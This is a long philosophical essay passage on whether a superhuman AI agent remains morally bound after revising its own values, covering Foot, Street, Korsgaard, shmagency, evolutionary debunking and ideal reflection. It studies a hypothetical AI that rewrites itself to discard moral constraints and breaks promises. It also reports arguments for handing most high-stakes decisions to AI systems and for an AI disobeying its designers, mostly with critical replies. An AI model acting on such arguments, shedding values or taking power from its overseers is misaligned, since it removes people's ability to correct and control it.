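Foot suspected that people who call morality inescapable are reporting a feeling that strict moral teaching has given them. Someone can feel that they have to keep a promise although nothing forces them to and they expect no penalty, just as someone can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downwards. She thought that people who try to settle the matter by stressing the word "ought" are trying to give it "a magic force". If she was right, an agent that lost this feeling when it revised its values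 would not be overlooking any fact.

Foot's critics thought her view left morality defenceless, because people without the right desires would have no reason to be moral and no reason to acquire those desires. Foot answered with the siege of Leningrad, where only the citizens' loyalty kept the German army out, and the citizens did not panic at the thought that loyalty is optional. She suggested that moral people might think of themselves as volunteers who have banded together to fight for liberty and justice. This is a good answer when most people share the cause, but it is less reassuring when a volunteer who has left is stronger than all the others combined.

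Foot had earlier held that everyone has a reason to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in 1959 that people need the virtues as they need their limbs. Humans pursue their aims among other humans, who can help or get in the way, so everyone benefits from being the kind of person who keeps promises. She later doubted this because justice sometimes harms a person more than it benefits them. A superhuman agent is a harder case because it does not need our help and we can't get in its way, so even a general disposition to keep promises may not benefit it.

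Foot returned to the needs of living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She described natural goodness as "What any living thing needs for its particular life" in *The Natural*, a Philosophy Experiments interview about the book. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* explains that whether an individual has this goodness depends on how it relates to the life form of its species. An owl that cannot see in the dark is defective, but a mole with the same eyesight is not.

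Foot extended this to morality. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command* reports that she derived the obligation to keep promises from the human form of life, although she did not think it was absolute. She called justice an "Aristotelian necessity", meaning something without which a certain good cannot come about. For example, a farmer can safely lend seed in spring only if he can trust his neighbour to return it after the harvest. On this view, people who break their word whenever it suits them are defective as human beings, whatever they want.

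The implications for a nonhuman agent are unclear. If it belonged to a population of similar agents that relied on one another's word, breaking promises could be a defect in it too. But this might be true only of promises to other members of the population, since their way of life would not depend on whether humans could rely on them. If the agent were the only one of its kind and changed how it lived every month, it might not have a form of life, and then nothing it did could count as a defect of this sort.

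The agent is not defective just because the widow, who has a human form of life, needs people to keep their promises to her. A wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars is a perfectly good wasp, even though caterpillars need it not to. Foot's later theory therefore supports morality more strongly than her 1972 paper does for humans, but more weakly for the agent, which she could at least have called a villain in 1972.

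### Reasons that depend on what the agent values

Bernard Williams, who denied that Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army, would say that the agent has a reason to fetch the watch only if it could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from its present motives. An agent that says it doesn't care about the promise might still have such a reason without having noticed it. Suppose that it still wants its records to be accurate, and that it has recorded that the widow will get the watch. But a sufficiently thorough revision would remove all such motives, and on Williams's view the agent would then have no reason to keep the promise.

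Sharon Street's constructivism extends this dependence to every truth about what there is reason to do. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a course on metaphysical grounding, states her view exactly. On this view, a fact is a reason for an agent to do something because the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other normative judgements.

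To see what "withstands scrutiny" means, suppose Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying is in fact the only way to do so. Street holds that Ann cannot, while fully aware of both, also judge that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Her own standpoint therefore implies that she has a reason to fly. This holds even if she doesn't know that flying is the only way, so people can be wrong about their reasons.

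Judgements can also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the chilli in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long life, but she doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street resolves such conflicts in favour of the deeper judgement, where depth depends on how strongly the person holds it and how central it is to their other judgements. This test would be hard to apply to an agent that can adjust the strength and centrality of its judgements whenever it likes.

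Street accepts her theory's alarming implication that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. This Caligula aims only to maximise the suffering of others, and he has made no mistake about the facts or about what follows from his values. The same reasoning applies to the agent at the mine. If no judgement it still holds supports fetching the watch, it has no reason to fetch it, and if it values finishing on time, it has a reason not to.

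*Applications in Metaethics* disputes Street's claim that she reaches such results without relying on any substantive view about what matters. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome. It follows from her standpoint that he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he actually has one. Street therefore has to explain why Ann's judgements create reasons for Ann but not for Bob. She answers that an agent should, in an important sense, be identified with its deepest values. But someone who doubts that Caligula's values give him any reason to torture people will doubt that this explanation is enough.

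Street has since tried to find an ethics that every agent has reason to accept. She suggests that every agent faces the same problem, which is that it can lose what it is attached to. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she suggests that the best solution might be to adopt a standpoint of pure awareness that does not belong to any one person, from which an ethics of compassion follows. A superhuman agent could solve the problem more directly, by deleting an attachment as soon as it became painful. Even if the agent became compassionate, this ethics does not use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation, so we could not use it to determine whether the agent had an obligation to the widow.

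### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Kant thought that moral obligations come from reason itself and therefore bind all rational beings. His Categorical Imperative requires an agent to act only on principles that it could adopt as laws for every rational agent. "Break promises whenever keeping them is inconvenient" seems to fail this test, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would rely on promises and making them would be pointless.

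Greenberg (2011), answering a reader's question about intelligent species on other planets, wrote that on a view like Kant's, no rational species could fail to share the moral judgements of all the others. This does not follow, since a standard can bind someone who has never accepted it. Kantians have to show something else, namely that an agent which rejects morality is making a mistake that its own reasoning could reveal. Korsgaard's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is the best-known attempt. It runs roughly as follows:

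1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. Until the agent has answered, the desire has no authority over it.
2. To answer, the agent needs a principle, and it gets its principles from what Korsgaard calls practical identities, which are descriptions under which it values itself. A woman who values herself as an artist and as a French citizen has obligations to her pupils and her compatriots.
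3. The agent can give up any one of these identities, but it must have some if it is to act for reasons. Whatever it values, it values because it has chosen to, so it must also value its own capacity for rational choice. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity".
4. Other people have the same capacity. If the agent values humanity in itself and not in them, it is incoherent.
5. An agent that values humanity in everyone must act on principles that everyone could share, and this commits it to morality.

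When the agent seals the shaft, it treats finishing the job as worthwhile. By Korsgaard's argument, this commits it to valuing its own capacity to choose what is worthwhile, and then to valuing the widow's capacity too. Ignoring her whenever convenient contradicts that commitment. The agent therefore ought to have fetched the watch, and would see this if it thought clearly enough about what it was already doing.

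Critics have attacked the third step by arguing that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. A canvas makes a beautiful painting possible, but the canvas need not be beautiful. The fourth step is also open to doubt, because Caligula might value his own power of choice because it is his, just as many people value their own children more than other people's. Korsgaard would reply that he cannot justify this by a principle that everyone could share, but this reply assumes that he has to, which he disputes.

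Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, starts from a less ambitious premise, that humans are finite, vulnerable and dependent on one another. She argues that no group of such beings could consistently adopt principles that undermine its members' agency, so they must reject harm, coercion and deception. A superhuman agent would still be finite, but humans might be unable to hurt it or offer it anything it needed. O'Neill would then have to explain why it must reason as a member of a group that includes humans.

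### Can an agent stop being an agent?

If the agent asks why it should care about being consistent, Korsgaard's constitutivist answer is that something isn't really acting unless it at least tries to follow the principles of practical reason. In his "shmagency" objection, Enoch grants this for the sake of argument and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a shmagent, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. The shmagent doesn't mind if Korsgaard shows that it is not an agent, and tells her, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like."

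Enoch compares agency to chess. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is correct, but that move matters only if the players have a reason to play, and the rules do not give them one. If the building is about to collapse, they should run outside instead. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that these norms cannot provide that reason.

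Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, playing any game is acting, and so is deciding to stop, so agency covers everything that people do intentionally. Second, a player can leave the board to think about whether chess is worth playing, but nobody can set agency aside to ask whether it is worthwhile, because thinking about what to do is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent that really asks for a reason is therefore already doing what agents do, and one that merely produces the sounds does not challenge the theory.

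J. David Velleman makes a similar point by asking who is raising the question. If the shmagent is choosing between agency and shmagency, it is an agent. If it is doing something other than choosing, we do not know what it is asking for.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) thinks constitutivists are right to reject Enoch's objection but wrong to call agency inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. Leaving agency on purpose takes one last action, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as Silverstein can leave his office even though he must first do something in it. He argues that the norms of agency have authority because asking what reasons someone has makes sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody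 had a reason to be an agent.

These replies work fairly well for humans, who can stop being agents only by losing most of their other abilities. They are harder to apply to an agent that can rewrite the machinery it uses to deliberate. Ferrero allows that an agent could deliberately turn itself into something that merely follows its desires or watches the weather, but he points out that it would still be following the norms of agency while making and carrying out that decision. Korsgaard could therefore condemn the agent if it rewrote itself to get out of fetching the watch, just as we would condemn someone who drank himself unconscious to avoid giving evidence.

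Once the agent has rewritten itself, however, there may no longer be an agent for the norms to bind. Such beings do not worry Ferrero, because they cannot ask for reasons and so cannot challenge his theory. But whether the thing at the mine ought to have fetched the watch, which is our question, does not depend on whether it can take part in a philosophical argument.

Ferrero also says that there is no reason to expect a shmagent's life to resemble an agent's, except by a bizarre coincidence. But self-rewriting would make the resemblance easy to explain. The agent might want its successor to run rescues as well as it does, and so copy everything needed for planning and conversation, leaving out only the disposition to ask whether everyone could share its principles. The successor would behave much as the agent did, except when morality would have constrained it.

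Ferrero could reply that this successor is still an agent, since he defines agency broadly as the capacity to respond to reasons for action and to give and ask for them. On this definition, the successor shows only that Korsgaard's more demanding account describes something optional. This reply saves the general idea that agency is a source of norms, but it doesn't establish a duty to keep a promise to the widow. Ferrero explicitly leaves aside the task of deriving particular norms from the nature of agency, and it is hard to see how his broad definition could yield this one.

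Constitutivists therefore face a trade-off. If they define agency broadly enough to derive morality from it, a self-rewriting agent can remove part of what the definition requires and still plan. If they include only what every planner needs, they may not be able to derive morality.

The most promising way to argue that the agent is still bound would be to find something moral that planning itself requires. An agent with long plans must be able to rely on its own earlier decisions, which is rather like keeping promises to itself. But it only needs to respect those decisions as far as its plans depend on them, and by the time it seals the shaft, none of its plans includes the watch.

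### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists can say that it is wrong for the agent to break the promise without finding anything in the agent that makes it wrong. They are expressing their own attitude, as we do when we call the Conditioners bad, and the agent need not share it. *John Hare's God's Command* describes a related view, on which anyone who says that a promise creates an obligation is expressing their own support for the practice of promising, and does not deduce the obligation from the fact that someone said certain words.

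Expressivists can answer the objection that, on their view, the agent would have no obligation if we did not disapprove. They treat this as another moral claim and ask whether to accept it. Most of us oppose breaking promises to widows even in imaginary cases where nobody minds, so we should reject the claim.

If moral judgements express plans, we can give a similar answer. A father can plan to go on supporting his children even if he stops loving them. Likewise, we can plan to keep our promises even if we come to have the agent's aims, and we can express this plan by saying the agent has a reason to keep its promise.

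Korsgaard thinks that expressivists cannot account for the authority of morality, and it is easy to see why from the agent's point of view. The agent can express its opposition to spending ten minutes on a watch, just as we can express ours to leaving the watch behind. Expressivists will say that the agent is mistaken, but that again expresses their own attitude. They can reply that nobody has any other way of judging the matter, and that realists also use their own moral convictions to decide which moral facts there are. This reply still does not establish an obligation that the agent itself would have to recognise.

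According to error theorists, the agent had no moral obligation to fetch the watch, before or after it revised its values, and a human rescuer would have had none either. On their view, the morality it discarded was a set of false beliefs. Mackie could still agree that the agent broke a rule most people accept and that the widow suffered for it, since these are ordinary facts.

Error theory is the only one of these positions on which discarding morality brings an agent closer to the truth. It also requires us to give up more of our moral beliefs than the others do, including the belief that Caligula violates an obligation when he tortures people. Many philosophers are more confident of that belief than of any argument for error theory.

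### What the agent could remove

We can sort these positions by asking what the obligation to fetch the watch depends on, and whether the agent could remove it by changing itself.

| Position | What the obligation, or the reason to comply, rests on | Could the agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | The promise, and a fact about what promises require | No |
| Foot in 1972 | A moral rule for the obligation; the agent's own concerns for the reason | The reason, but not the obligation |
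| Foot in *Natural Goodness* | The form of life of the agent's species | Perhaps, if it ever had one that requires keeping promises to humans |
| Williams | Motives from which it could reason its way to complying | Yes |
| Street | The agent's other normative judgements | Yes |
| Korsgaard | The capacity for reflective choice | Only by rewriting how it deliberates |
| Expressivism | Nothing in the agent; the speaker's attitude is what the judgement expresses | No |
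| Error theory | Nothing | There is nothing to remove |

Even if the agent can remove the basis of a reason, the timing matters. It made its promise sincerely and cared about promises until the revision. So even on Williams's and Street's views, before the revision it had a reason to fetch the watch, ask the widow to release it from the promise, or arrange for a miner to go down instead. It could have spent ten minutes doing one of these and then discarded its values without leaving the promise unkept. If it foresaw that it would stop caring and went ahead anyway, it acted against a reason it still had, even if it had none by the time it sealed the shaft.

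## Would greater intelligence find moral truths?

If moral realists are right that some moral truths hold whatever anyone wants, the agent that left the widow's watch in the tunnel may have made a mistake. We might expect it to discover this, since it is so much better than we are at finding things out, but it would need evidence. Humans have mostly relied on their moral convictions, which they check against one another and against the facts. According to one influential argument, these convictions are poor evidence of moral truths as realists understand them.

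### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.
2. A realist must say whether this influence had anything to do with the moral truth.
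3. If it had nothing to do with it, most of our moral judgements are probably false, because only a remarkable coincidence would have led us to true ones.
4. If it did, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one.

Street thinks that selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral opinions, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those that have groomed it or shared food with it, and that these tendencies shaped the opinions people later formed. The first step therefore does not require genes for the opinions themselves. If we had evolved like lions, males would often feel called upon to kill young that were not theirs, females would hardly hold it against them, and our considered moral views would probably be different too.

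To illustrate the third step, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may answer that humans have a compass, because they can reflect on and correct their values. But as the regress argument showed, we can examine our values only by relying on other values we hold. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to check the rest, so reflection is like sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

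As for the fourth step, Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street proposes instead that moral judgements work somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who think they ought to repay favours usually do, so they get more help. This explains the judgement's spread equally well whether it is true or false. Eyesight differs because ancestors who misjudged where a cliff was would fall off it, whereas false beliefs about what is good could serve them very well if those beliefs led them to feed their children.

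Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. T. M. Scanlon's realism does not rely on tracking. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), it therefore avoids Street's version of the dilemma but faces another.

David Enoch's reply matters most for superhuman agents. He assumes that survival is generally good. Selection made us value survival because creatures that value it tend to have more descendants, so it led us to value something good without tracking the truth. But whether survival is good is one of the judgements in doubt. The assumption may be acceptable, since we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. But any agent could defend its values in the same way. An agent trained to finish rescues on schedule could assume that keeping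 to a schedule is good, and conclude that its training had led it to the moral truth.

### An agent that did not evolve

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives reasons to think that an artificial agent would face the dilemma too, even though it is not a product of natural selection. The paper compares learning where your values came from to discovering that someone has given you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The discovery takes away your justification for the belief without showing that it is false. An AI system will know that humans helped choose its first values. It will also know that these humans were products of evolution, that they were not fully rational, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have little to do with truth.

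The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that designers build AI systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution is indifferent to morality. But designers can aim only at what seems good to them, and evolution has influenced what does. If it made their moral judgment unreliable, an agent that faithfully copied that judgment would be no more reliable. Starting the agent as a blank slate would not help much either, because its values would then depend on a learning algorithm that someone has to choose and on data that would probably come mostly from humans.

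Designers might instead tell the agent to follow the true morality, whatever that turns out to be. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious debunking argument, according to which evolution has made our values so wrong that we cannot correct them. In that case, we could not trust our judgement that the agent should follow the true morality, because that is also a value judgement. They think such sweeping debunking arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

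An agent that accepted the ambitious argument and dropped all its inherited convictions would get rid of any mistaken ones, but it would also have nothing to test a moral claim against. It would still know how much the false news hurt the families at the mine, but it would no longer have the conviction that hurting people is bad.

A more cautious agent could keep most of its convictions and use them to examine the rest. Many debunking arguments have limited targets, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that animals count for less than humans. If the agent concludes that its makers ranked humans above animals only because their ancestors lived in rival groups and learned to favour their own kind, it might reasonably drop the ranking. But concern for friends and family may have similar origins, and Dale and Saad worry that an AI would then drop that too. They also worry that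 it might seek out debunking arguments against values it wants to discard. A superhuman agent could trace the history of its convictions far better than we can, but it would still have to judge which kinds of history discredit a conviction.

### Comparisons with mathematics and Go

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses mathematics as a model for moral knowledge. Mathematicians know a great deal about numbers even though they can't observe them. If a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial each prove a theorem correctly, they all get the same result. Sekatskaya thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about them.

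A proof shows what follows from certain axioms, but not which axioms to accept. According to Clarke-Doane's *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* (2022), disagreements about axioms are ultimately disagreements about intuitions. Ethics has the same difficulty. For example, Bentham's Bulldog counts both totalism and critical-level theory among the most plausible views about which populations are best. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists hold that an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level.

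Suppose the critical level is 10 and the agent could create a million people with a welfare of 5 each. On the total view, this would make the world better by 5 million units. A standard critical-level view counts each new life as its welfare minus 10, so the world would become worse by 5 million units. Both views are consistent, and an agent could prove any number of theorems about them without learning which to accept.

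In geometry, this kind of disagreement does little harm. Euclid assumed that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel. In other geometries there are none, or many, and each geometry is true of its own kind of space. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, describes a position that extends this treatment to much of mathematics, with a single set of whole numbers but many variations on other structures. People who choose different axioms can then all be right, each about a different structure. But the agent has to either create the million people or not. If it learned that it ought to create them in the totalist's sense of "ought" and ought not to in the critical-level theorist's sense, it would still not know whether to create them.

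Lu's comparison with AlphaGo, whose moves professional Go players began to study, gives little support to Lu's view that a superintelligence would be much more likely than humans to discover moral facts, if discoverable moral facts exist. AlphaGo chose the moves that it calculated gave it the best chance of winning. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play against itself, see which moves lead to victory and adjust its play. An agent has no similar way to check whether its moral theory is correct.

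Designers could use human approval as a substitute for the missing score. Developers already train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sekatskaya objects that these people are rarely experts in ethics, and that the models learn to please them with a confident tone and attractive formatting. If AlphaGo had learned from spectators' votes on which moves looked best, it would have become good at pleasing spectators and might have learned to avoid moves that professionals later adopted.

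Still, an agent can check some parts of its moral reasoning. The agent at the mine predicted that hopeful families would stay at home, and it could check whether they did. Many moral disputes depend partly on predictions of this kind. Lu also expects a superintelligence to remove framing effects, which lead people to judge the same choice differently depending on how it is worded. If a person approves of a medical programme described by the lives it saves and condemns the same programme described by the deaths it allows, at least one of these judgements is wrong, whatever the moral truth is. Greater intelligence would help an agent correct errors like these, but it is much less clear that it would help with disagreements about what matters for its own sake.

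### When agreement would be evidence

If several separately built agents revised their values from scratch and all arrived at the same morality, their agreement might be indirect evidence that they had found moral truths. Matching accounts from two witnesses are likewise more credible when the witnesses have never met.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to agree anyway. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose we begin by giving a probability of 0.5 to the claim that there are moral truths these agents can discover. We expect them to agree with probability 0.8 if there are such truths and 0.2 if there are not. If they do agree, the probability that there are discoverable moral truths becomes

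(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that the agents learned from much the same data, so that they would agree with probability 0.7 even if there were no truths to discover. The result is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53,

and their agreement has hardly told us anything. Disagreement would be evidence too. It would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first case, but only to 0.4 in the second. Language models that learn from overlapping collections of human writing are in the second position, like witnesses who have read the same newspaper.

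Agents may also agree because they have similar needs. Sekatskaya distinguishes the discovery of objective moral truths from convergent evolution, in which different species develop similar traits because they face similar problems. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both have streamlined bodies although they are not closely related. Similarly, any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Artificial agents that had to cooperate might arrive at many of our moral rules even if there were no objective moral truths.

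Sekatskaya thinks that either process could lead AI systems to share our values. But a rule that agents adopt in order to cooperate may serve no purpose for a superhuman agent that no longer gains from cooperating, whereas a moral truth would still hold. Even if the agent kept a rule against killing members of its own group, that rule might not protect humans. Sekatskaya recognises that an AI able to rewrite itself could delete such values, but argues that it might choose to keep them if it identified with them and humans gave it rights.

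In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) doubts that humans and machines would continue to agree about morality. People have deep habits, so it can disorient them to find that their usual way of seeing things is wrong, and Delacroix thinks such surprises are important to moral change. Computers don't have habits in this sense, so she expects their moral outlook to move away from ours until the two sides probably can't understand each other. Her argument gives us reason to expect humans and machines to develop their moral views differently, but they could still reach the same conclusions if there are moral truths to find. Agreement despite this difference would be better evidence of such truths than agreement between two similar machines.

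The best test would use agents with different designs and different data, and look for agreement on judgements that neither their training nor their interests would lead us to expect. The agents would also have to reason independently. Dale and Saad point out that separating the agents and telling them they are separated may not be enough, because some might coordinate without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the entrance, each expecting the other to go there.

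### What we would think after ideal reflection

Some philosophers hold that people should do what an ideal adviser would recommend. Your ideal adviser is an imagined version of you who knows all the relevant facts, reasons without mistakes, and tells you what to want in your actual situation. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A realist could treat the result as evidence of moral truth, while a constructivist might say that it makes moral claims true.

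Bentham's Bulldog argues that we already have reason to do what we would want after reflection. If your drink is poisoned and you would refuse it if you knew, you have a reason not to drink it. This example is convincing because you want to stay alive both before and after you learn about the poison. But reflecting on your values may change what you want. If a thousand years of reflection would make you stop caring about your friends, it is far from obvious that you have a reason to stop caring about them today.

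Reflection may also have several endpoints. Suppose a woman is attracted to totalism, the view that a population is better if its total welfare is higher, but is sure that a vast population with lives barely worth living could not be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Totalism implies that it could, because a trillion people with a welfare of 1 have a total of a trillion, while ten billion people with a welfare of 90 have a total of only 900 billion. If she studies the arguments for totalism first, she may decide that her reaction to the vast population only shows how badly humans imagine large numbers. If she thinks about the vast population first, she may reject totalism. Either way, she could end up with a consistent view and see no reason to change it. A superhuman agent could go through the arguments in every possible order, but if different orders led to different views,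 it would have to decide which order to trust.

Bentham's Bulldog allows that ideal reflection could lead people to different moral views. If there are no moral facts, they suggest that an AI should act like a parliament in which each view gets votes in proportion to the share of humans who would hold it after ideal reflection. In their made-up example, 50 per cent of people become totalists, 20 per cent critical-level theorists, and 30 per cent accept a view on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. This could be a fair compromise, but someone must first decide whose reflection counts and how much people may change before they stop representing us.

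Bentham's Bulldog also quotes with approval the aims that the AI company Anthropic has set for its model Claude. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it wants Claude to follow the consensus that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it wants Claude to follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, refined by further reflection. These aims give Claude no way to tell which case it is in.

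### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argued that humans should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should be ones that reflect on morality and revise their values. Almost every past society did things that we now think terrible, so we are probably making serious mistakes as well. Even if an AI pointed these out, most people would ignore it, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and they could decide faster. Before the handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would require that:

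- there is strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other motives;
- they are good at philosophy, want to find moral truths, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold;
- they remain willing to change their values and do not try to make their present ones permanent;
- their preferences are stable enough to change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of current systems;
- they are vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most decisions;
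- they have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The requirement that the AIs be good at philosophy is the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical ability. Suppose an AI concludes that it ought to create the million people with a welfare of 5, and the philosophers disagree. They can check its logic, but if the disagreement comes down to intuitions, they can't tell whether the AI has seen something they missed or made a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics does not seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are, but thinks there is a decent chance that we will eventually build AIs that can answer every difficult ethical question.

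Some critics prefer that humans consult AIs but keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would be like letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But we know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, and there is no comparable record of results for moral judgement.

A company or government could also build AIs that serve its own interests. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments might hand over power only if rival companies' leading models all agree on the plan. This would make it harder for one company to get its way, but if the models had learned from similar data, their agreement would be weak evidence that the plan was right.

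Critics also object that a handoff would take power from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and that a human monopoly on power would exclude digital minds, which may be most of the beings affected by future decisions. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove them. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to include a legal procedure for taking power back, but this would work only as long as the AIs, which would be much more powerful than humans, chose to respect it.

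Bentham's Bulldog has a stronger reply to people who fear that the AIs' morality would be alien to us, which is that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway unless someone permanently fixes the present ones. Few of us would be glad if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. If nobody guides the change, the values that last will be those best at spreading. This is a good reason to want reflection to influence the future, but it does not show that AIs should do the reflecting without us.

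Dale and Saad propose a more cautious arrangement, in which a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks may act only when most or all of its members agree. They describe a test using three copies of a language model. One argues as a utilitarian, one for strict moral duties and one for common-sense morality. The experimenters give them fabricated evidence that we evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected with any moral truth, then ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing. This arrangement could prevent disasters even if nobody knew the moral truth, except in situations such as driving on a motorway, where doing nothing is also dangerous. However, it would tend to block a surprising moral discovery that only one member had made.

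Sekatskaya thinks that an AI would have a moral obligation to disobey its designers' instructions if it discovered that those instructions conflicted with the moral truth. But agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, so an AI that recognised this obligation might still follow its instructions.

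## Would knowing what is right change what the agent wants?

People who know that something is wrong often do it anyway, but the knowledge usually makes them at least a little reluctant. We can't assume that a superhuman agent would feel even that reluctance. The agent at the mine might discover that moral realism is true and that it ought to keep its promises, even to people who can do nothing for it. It once promised a second widow that it would bring up her husband's ring from another tunnel. Fetching the ring would take only ten minutes, but it would serve none of the agent's aims, so the agent may not want to go even though it knows it ought to.

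Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out three conditions that must all hold if intelligence alone is to make an agent moral:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Knowing it compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but does not rule it out, and he admits that it would defeat most of his reasons for expecting a superintelligent agent to keep a bad goal.

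Even if all three conditions hold, the result might be bad for humans. Häggström recalls Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality could be hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure, so an agent that acted on this morality would put our matter to more efficient use. *What might superintelligences value?* also warns that agents designed to be friendly to humans might one day realise that we do not matter. This is no objection to the three conditions, because an agent could act morally without treating us well.

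### Whether moral judgements motivate

Motivational internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motive to do it. Externalists think the motive comes from something besides the judgement, such as a desire to do what is right. Most people have this desire, but an agent could lack it. This dispute is about what motivates an agent, whereas Williams's claim about Owen Wingrave was about what an agent has reason to do.

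Everyday reactions seem to favour internalism, but externalists can explain them too. If a friend says she ought to give blood, agrees that she easily could, and then shows no inclination to do it and no guilt, we start to doubt that she meant what she said. We would also doubt someone who said a pan was red hot and then picked it up with bare hands, because nearly everyone wants to avoid burns. Yet nobody thinks the judgement "this pan is hot" contains a motive. Our friend may likewise surprise us only because nearly everyone wants to do what is right.

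The usual test case is the amoralist. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung describes amoralists as people who have an excellent theoretical understanding of morality, and might write good papers on ethics or give good advice, but feel no motivation to do what they say they ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists can accept that an amoralist believes what he says. Some internalists deny this, arguing that he doesn't fully grasp the moral concept, or that by "I ought to" he means only that other people would say he ought to. Others adopt a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

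The weaker view does not help much here, because a superhuman agent may not meet the further condition. Dung argues that internalism is a view about when to call something a moral judgement and does not predict what a machine will do. On this reading, the strong view does not guarantee, as it seems to, that an agent which knows what is right will have some motive to do it. If the agent says that it ought to fetch the ring and then seals the tunnel without hesitation, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged that it ought to, but this conclusion does not change what the agent did.

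A strong internalist might argue that any sufficiently intelligent agent would make genuine moral judgements, and would therefore be motivated to act on them. The argument is valid, but strong internalism makes its premise harder to believe, because intelligence would have to give the agent a motive as well as the right answers. Similarly, if we decided that nobody really knows French unless they love French poetry, everyone who knew French would love French poetry, but we could no longer assume that any clever person can learn French.

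Strong internalism also guarantees only some motive, whereas Häggström's third condition requires a motive strong enough to produce action. A smoker can sincerely judge that he ought to stop, feel some motive to stop, and light another cigarette. The agent might likewise be slightly inclined to fetch the ring and much more inclined to finish on time.

Internalism is also difficult to combine with realism. Expressivists can easily explain why moral judgements motivate, since they think such judgements express something like plans. But on their view there are no independent moral facts for a superior intellect to discover. Realists who think moral judgements are beliefs about such facts have to explain how a belief could move anyone by itself, which Hume thought impossible.

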